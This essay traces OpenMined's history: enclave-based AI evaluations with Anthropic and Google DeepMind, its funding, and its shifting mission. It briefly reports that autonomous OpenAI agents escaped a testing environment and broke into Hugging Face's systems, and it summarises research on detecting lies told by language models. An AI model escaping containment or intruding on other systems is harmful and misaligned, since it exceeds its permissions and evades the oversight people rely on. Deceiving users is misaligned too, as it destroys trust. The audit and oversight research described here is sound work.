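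### The 2024 trial

In 2024 OpenMined tried out an enclave evaluation with the AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, a frontier AI company. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al., November 2024) describes the trial. It used GPT-2, which was already public, in place of one of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from CAMEL Biology, a public collection of questions and answers, in place of the institute's secret test data.

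Each organisation set up its own PySyft server and loaded its asset and a mock version onto it. OpenMined's software also ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud service. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor to support enclaves. Both organisations had to adjust their firewalls and approve the connections between the three machines.

As in Rachel's study, a researcher wrote the code using the mock versions and submitted it for approval, with rules for how the code could use the real assets and who would receive the results. Staff at the institute and Anthropic reviewed the code separately. They could check the enclave's attestation through services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA before signing their approval. The two servers then sent the model and the questions to the enclave over an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the approved code, returned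 the results to the researcher, erased what was left and shut down.

In the social media audits, only the platform could refuse a request. Here, either the institute or Anthropic could refuse, so Anthropic could not use the institute's questions for anything the institute had not approved.

Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. Trask and colleagues report that writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds in total, with everybody on a call. Moving the assets, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reaching agreement. Some participants wanted a simple sign that the enclave was secure, like the lock icon in a web browser, instead of the technical details they had to check. Trask and colleagues had also planned to judge the method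 by how long each organisation needed to get internal permission for the trial, but they published no figure. That time could easily exceed the half-hour on the call.

The trial showed that a government body and an AI company could jointly control an evaluation. It was weaker evidence that they would trust the system with anything valuable, because neither had secrets at stake. OpenMined acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, published in August 2026, that the trial had not reached the central goal of protecting both sides' confidential assets.

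The trial also left parts of the evaluation exposed. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, which may reveal what a test is designed to detect even when the questions stay hidden. The researcher could see the model's architecture, the design of its layers and connections. GPT-2's architecture was not secret, but a company might consider the architecture of its latest model a trade secret.

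Beers and Toner wrote that expanding the system to the largest models would take significant engineering but that the foundational research problems had been solved. Trask and colleagues were more cautious and listed problems for further research, including how to hide a model's architecture. Another was that the largest models run on clusters of many processors, and the timing of messages between the processors could leak information about the model. Beers and Toner had some ties to OpenMined. Toner had given feedback on its 2023 audit post, and their research centre at Georgetown University had supported PySyft's early development.

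The final report of the congressional AI Task Force, as quoted by OpenMined, mentioned the trial and called PETs one of the most promising ways to balance the usefulness of data with privacy. But the report's recommendations on data privacy concerned access to data, and the Senate's earlier interest in PETs had concerned personal information. The trial had a different purpose, which was to give outsiders access to models.

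OpenMined also extended its method to training data. Its *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a demonstration with the research group EleutherAI, which hosted a non-public training dataset that outsiders could query through PySyft.

### Security flaws and a private model

Enclaves have a history of security flaws. Trask and colleagues mention attacks that read traces of other programs' data inside a processor, attacks that disturb a chip to make it produce errors, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. They argue that the discovery of these attacks helped enclaves on ordinary processors mature, though in 2024 the version for graphics processors was still in public testing. Repairing old flaws does not rule out new ones, and a single failure could do serious harm. Someone who obtained a chip's signing key could forge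 its attestations, and a developer could not take back stolen weights.

Google DeepMind was nevertheless willing to put a private model in an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using PySyft. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model with prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

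By then OpenMined had a partial solution to the problem of exposed code. Secret code consists mostly of ordinary operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers, that are not secret themselves. The owner can hide the sensitive parts, and the software then checks that the hidden code uses only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other party can therefore approve the code without reading all of it.

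This did not fully work for Gemini. Google's code included proprietary components that the team judged too hard to replace, so the evaluators could not inspect all of the code or check it all against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The enclave also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud provider, but here the provider also owned the model under test, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the method is meant to require. The 2024 trial had avoided this particular problem by using Microsoft's cloud.

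The method has now protected a company's real weights and an evaluator's real test questions, but it has not yet been used on the largest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Google and OpenMined call "frontier class", is a small, inexpensive model from 2025 that fitted on a single H100. *Double Blind Evals* leaves models that need many processors to future work. It also gives no scores, so it provides evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety. The secrecy also limits Google, which cannot correct a particular bad answer unless the evaluators disclose it, and that could reveal something about their questions.

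### What else auditors need

Protecting confidential information does not ensure that an evaluator learns enough. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how three resources affect an audit: access to the model's internals, the number of queries the auditor can make, and the size of the detection program the auditor can use. They trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit and varied the resources each network received.

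More queries and a larger detection program helped most in estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Seeing inside the classifier added little, because the answer depends on its average outputs. Access determined whether a detection program could catch a developer secretly substituting the model's response to a different input. Programs that saw only the final prediction did no better than chance.

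For the third audit, Goyal and colleagues tried to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the model's internal layers averaged 0.90. Those trained on only 100 transcripts but with access to one internal layer averaged 0.92, and those with 3,000 transcripts and that layer averaged 0.98. But even the detectors with the most data and access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not trained on, so access to a model's internal layers is useful but not a dependable way to catch it lying.

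In the 2024 trial and the Gemini evaluations, evaluators queried a model and collected its answers, much as they would through an ordinary API but with more privacy. These results suggest that an enclave could also run approved code to examine the model's internal layers, giving an auditor deeper access without the weights. The developer would have to agree to release the code's output, and the auditor would still need a safeguard against a swapped model, such as the registry OpenMined proposed to Ofcom.

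Researchers also need legal protection, which an enclave cannot provide. A company can suspend the account of someone who tests its model without permission, or threaten to sue them. Beers and Toner recommend a legal safe harbour against both, and the NTIA reported that several commenters had asked for protection from liability.

In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An enclave might have let them test that model without taking a copy, but OpenAI would still have had to approve the tests.

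## How far the organisation changed: mission, money and governance researchers

By the end of 2024, outsiders had used PySyft to study social media logs and to test a language model, neither of which had featured in OpenMined's publicity in 2021. These new uses do not necessarily mean that the organisation changed its purpose. Its stated mission, funders, partners, staff work and policy papers are better evidence of a change in strategy, and they do not show AI governance replacing privacy. The mission statement moved towards AI governance and then back towards data, the largest grants went to AI oversight throughout, and the older work continued.

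### Changing descriptions of the mission

In its June 2022 submission to the White House, OpenMined gave its mission as unlocking "the stunning potential of non-public data to advance social good" while helping society deal with the hazards. This was already broader than making private machine learning easier to use. OpenMined also treated outside oversight of both government and technology companies as one of the most important uses of PETs. It wanted researchers to look for structural bias in the internal data of agencies such as the Internal Revenue Service, the Census Bureau and the Department of Justice.

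In a later profile on the website of Python Argentina, a programmers' association, OpenMined went further, describing its "primary focus" as building AI governance infrastructure and facilitating AI safety research. The profile is undated, but it mentions the UK AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, and gives OpenMined's membership as over 16,000. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) put membership at over 17,000 by September 2024, so OpenMined probably wrote the profile between those two dates. Arc's *OpenMined*, a page on a recruitment site, has the same membership figure as the profile and also puts AI safety research first.

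OpenMined's description of its mission in 2025 was mixed. Its job advertisement for a *Director of Strategic Partnerships*, online in April, gave the mission as advancing AI safety and PETs, and ended with a sentence about "decentralized ownership of data and intelligence", which reads like older text. In an August advertisement, OpenMined wrote instead that the data most useful for solving humanity's problems "remains locked away due to privacy concerns".

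OpenMined's current mission is stated in the title of its *Building the public network for non-public information*. The network would let people query data in hospitals, laboratories and private devices without moving it. AI safety is fourth in a list of fields that would benefit, after medicine, climate and education. OpenMined's home page, *The missing layer for collective intelligence*, addresses publishers, genomics researchers, creators who want to earn money from their past work, and AI auditors.

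Some of this variation probably reflects the readers OpenMined had in mind. The April advertisement appeared on the website of Effective Altruism New Zealand, part of a movement that treats reducing AI risk as one of its main causes. OpenMined also left old text in place. Its fundraising page, Open Collective's *OpenMined*, had entries up to January 2025 but still gave the 2021 aim of lowering the barrier to private AI. A single profile is therefore weak evidence of strategy. But three descriptions from roughly 2024 and early 2025 put AI safety or governance first, which neither the 2021 publicity nor the 2022 mission statement had done.

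### The grants

OpenMined's funding changed more clearly than its wording. In 2021 the Sloan Foundation, which supports scientific research, gave it $648,000. The foundation's grants database entry, *Open Collective Foundation* (2021), describes this as two years of core operating support, or money for general running costs, for a community working on privacy-preserving AI.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had a narrower interest. It made all three of its grants to OpenMined under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The first, in April 2022, was $28,320 for research on PETs and technical infrastructure for AI safety. It later gave $6 million for software that would let outside researchers and auditors study advanced AI systems. *OpenMined* (2023), by Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, dates that grant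 to September 2023.

The third grant was $10,943,400 over two years for using PySyft and secure enclaves to evaluate frontier models. Good Ventures gives no award date, but the grant appears to date from June 2025. The job advertisement from that April supports a date in or after the spring, because it put the total raised so far at over $10 million, roughly the sum of the first two grants and OpenMined's other recorded income.

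The three grants total almost $17 million. Open Collective lists about $3.9 million in income from other donors over OpenMined's whole history to January 2025. The early donors included Meta, the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX and a digital health centre at the University of California, San Francisco. Twitter, Microsoft and Georgetown University first paid between February 2022 and July 2023, and account for about 40% of that income. Twitter's first payment came a month after it announced its partnership with OpenMined, and Microsoft's $500,000 matches its pledge to the Christchurch Call initiative. Money for audits therefore began to arrive before Open Philanthropy's first large grant, and Twitter and Microsoft were paying for software that outsiders would use to study them.

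A grant's purpose shows what the funder wanted, which may differ from how the recipient sees its work. Statistics offices also benefit when OpenMined uses audit money to improve PySyft. Still, no privacy grant on record is nearly as large as the last two from Open Philanthropy, and an organisation that depends on such grants has to deliver what they pay for.

### One set of tools for many governance problems

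Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest explanation of why privacy software might matter to AI governance, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. All four authors listed GovAI as an affiliation, and one of them, Trask, also listed Oxford and OpenMined.

The governance researchers compare the outside evaluation of an AI model with federated learning. In federated learning, a hospital releases only the changes to a model trained on its records. In an outside evaluation, a developer can similarly let a test run on its model and release only the score. In both cases, the owner wants to limit what it reveals, and the outside party wants proof that the right calculation ran on the right data or model. The five parts of structured transparency therefore apply to both.

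Bluemke and colleagues extend the argument to tasks other than evaluation. A company with a therapy chatbot could check the quality of its replies without reading anyone's conversations. Organisations that pool their data to build a model could share control of how it is used, or refuse to supply data unless the developer reports accidents. People could report an AI accident anonymously while proving that they work for a particular institution. The paper mentions the confusion after Twitter users posted large numbers of screenshots of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, some of them faked.

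These tasks also depend on each other. Suppose a developer wants to build a learning app for children on another company's language model. Outside evaluators first test whether the model is suitable for children, and a registry records which version passed. The developer then needs cryptographic proof that the answers it receives come from that version. If the registry cannot use the evaluators' results, or identifies models in a way the developer cannot check, the developer cannot tell whether the evaluation applies to the model it is using. Bluemke and colleagues conclude that the software for all these tasks should work together and rest on open standards, as the internet does. Otherwise, one company could own the infrastructure of AI governance. They wanted this settled before auditing procedures and standards became fixed.

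Trask and Prewitt had made almost the same argument about data in 2022, a year before Trask and his co-authors applied it to AI governance. Their example was a group of hospitals that opens its combined records to researchers through PETs. Combined data is worth more, so the network can pay the best prices for further data, grow quickly and become hard to avoid. If the network's software is proprietary, the software's owner can then charge whatever it likes. Trask and Prewitt wanted the US government to prevent this by favouring free and open-source standards.

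The 2023 paper reports no experiment and claims only that there "may be significant overlap" between the tools. OpenMined's pilots partly support this, since PySyft's code requests carried over from datasets to AI models with little change. But the 2024 trial also needed enclaves on graphics processors, and the Gemini evaluations needed a way to check code that one side could not read. The pilots tested only outside scrutiny, so they provide no evidence on chatbot monitoring, shared control or proving that an app uses an approved model.

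### Co-authors, funders and assessors

The researchers who developed these ideas also helped to fund and assess OpenMined's work. The clearest case is CSET, whose *Foundational Research Grants* lists OpenMined among the recipients of a programme that Helen Toner directs, for its work on the Christchurch Call initiative. The Open Collective ledger shows $549,600 from Georgetown University, starting in July 2023. In September 2024 CSET hosted a public discussion between Toner, Trask and Irina Bejan, who led pilots at OpenMined, and said on the event page that it had supported OpenMined. In February 2025 Toner and her colleague Kendrea Beers published their article on OpenMined. They used the Christchurch Call project as one of their two case studies and ended by asking the AI governance community to give such approaches more support.

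Toner had also worked at Open Philanthropy and been a research affiliate of GovAI. CSET began with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, according to a copy of the funder's page on the grants website Granted AI. Open Philanthropy was also OpenMined's largest known funder, and CSET supported OpenMined before writing about it.

None of this makes the article wrong. Beers and Toner knew the pilots closely, and they pointed out that every owner had kept a veto, which was awkward for OpenMined. But they were more confident than OpenMined that the basic research problems of enclave evaluation had been solved. Their article is more reliable as a well-informed account by supporters than as a judgement on whether the method works.

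Trask continued to write with governance researchers. He co-wrote the survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) with GovAI's Markus Anderljung, Ben Garfinkel and Lennart Heim, among others. Two other contributors, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, argued for protecting evaluators' test data in their 2025 paper on mutual privacy.

Several of the same people were involved in the Gemini evaluations of 2026. Trask is a research scientist at Google DeepMind and the head of OpenMined, and a paper by Trask and colleagues lists him under both Google and OpenMined. William Isaac, who helped announce the evaluations for Google DeepMind, had commented on drafts of the structured transparency papers. Miles Brundage, lead author on the 2020 report about checking AI developers' claims, took part for the evaluator, AVERI. These connections may well have helped Google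 trust an unfamiliar system with a private model. They also mean that people with a long-standing interest in the method worked for the model's owner, the software's maker and one of the evaluators.

### Privacy work that continued

OpenMined continued to work with statistical agencies alongside the audits. One of its projects was at the United Nations PET Lab, which started in January 2022 and tests privacy technology for official statistics. The exports one country records to another should match the other's recorded imports, but often they don't, and neither government may want to share its detailed records to find out why. OpenMined's software let the two sides look for the discrepancies without exchanging the records. In 2022 OpenMined was also working with the Census Bureau and the IRS, and on AdAstra, a project to connect private data servers at more than 100 universities and research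 institutions.

By 2024 OpenMined was helping the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy to analyse their data jointly. In April 2025 it listed its users for a registry of digital public goods, which are open technologies that serve development goals. The list included the UN, the US Census Bureau, statistical agencies in Brazil, Uruguay, Italy and Canada, the UK AI Safety Institute and the Christchurch Call. The list is self-reported and does not show how much each user relied on PySyft, but it suggests that OpenMined had not abandoned its work on data access.

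Other projects fell between privacy and AI governance. In 2024, Reddit began a trial with OpenMined to give researchers bulk access to Reddit data. This could help people study the platform, but it is different from auditing the algorithm that ranks posts. OpenMined also joined the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a launch partner. NAIRR is a US government programme that gives researchers computing power, data and models for AI research.

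OpenMined's policy papers changed more than its partners did. An early post it lists was about privacy regulation during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2023 it responded to US and Australian government consultations on AI, published a framework for the external scrutiny of frontier models, and gave evidence to the Senate. Its later papers covered more subjects. The 31 articles OpenMined credits to its policy team include pieces on AI governance summits, European rules for access to platform data, and Britain's planned National Data Library.

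There is less evidence about staff. In the portfolio piece *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer describes interviews and workshops for OpenMined between 2021 and 2023 with charities, AI labs, policy advisers and academics involved in AI auditing. The participants were strongly interested in enclaves. If the interviews began in 2021, staff were exploring AI audits before the Twitter partnership became public. In 2026 OpenMined advertised for a *Director of Global Policy & Research* to lead its policy team and represent it at major AI governance meetings. The advert listed data access and privacy-preserving AI as the director's topics.

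### Attribution-based control

OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* describes this newer idea as the organisation's "primary technical goal". Training usually combines what a model learns from every source into one set of weights, so nobody can easily tell how much a particular book or hospital contributed to an answer, or remove that contribution. Under attribution-based control, data owners would decide which answers their data helps to produce, and users would see and choose the sources they rely on. A publisher could then ask for payment when a model uses its articles.

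OpenMined argues that the lack of such control underlies many of AI's risks, including problems with evaluations, privacy, copyright, concentration of power and loss of control. The argument is much more convincing for copyright than for loss of control, because an AI system could pursue a harmful goal even if its users knew exactly where it had learned each fact. A LessWrong commenter made a similar objection in 2017, that encrypting an AI would not correct its goals.

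The idea also brings OpenMined back to making more data useful. In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), Trask and Strahm proposed a government programme modelled on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. They note that large increases in data have accompanied every major leap in AI, and want to open up data that developers cannot currently reach. This could make AI considerably more capable, so a funder worried about the risks of advanced AI might support OpenMined's evaluation software but have doubts about the programme.

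### Replacement, return or extension

The main evidence that AI governance replaced OpenMined's earlier mission is its funding. Open Philanthropy's grants were about 26 times the size of Sloan's, and the two large ones paid for AI audits and evaluations. Within about a year of the $6 million award, OpenMined was calling AI governance infrastructure its primary focus. It had also spent much of 2023 advising governments on AI accountability. This interpretation is inferred from the record, and none of the people involved has proposed it. It fits 2023 and 2024 fairly well, but it does not easily explain why the work for statistical agencies continued throughout, or why the mission statement returned to data at around the time of the largest evaluation grant.

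OpenMined describes its interest in AI oversight as continuous, which is close to the view that it returned to an early aim. In August 2026 it wrote that it had developed PySyft since its founding in 2017 while "focusing especially on the external oversight of AI systems". Trask's early writing on AI safety and the structured transparency paper's example of a bank audit support this account. But OpenMined wrote it to announce a successful evaluation, and its publicity in 2021 had emphasised privacy. The aim had also changed since 2017, when Trask was trying to help the owner of a dangerous AI keep control of it.

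On the third reading, OpenMined extended the same tools to new kinds of secret. Bluemke and colleagues make this argument about the technology, though not about OpenMined's history. The 2022 submission supports it, because it combined a mission about non-public data with a plan to open up Twitter's algorithm, more than a year before the $6 million grant. The 2025 registry entry also supports it, because it lists statistics offices and an AI safety institute as users of the same library. This reading explains why the older projects survived, but not why OpenMined put so much effort into enclaves for frontier models rather than into work on hospitals or censuses. Open Philanthropy's money is the most likely reason, and figures on how OpenMined's engineers divided their time would be the best test of how far that money changed their priorities.
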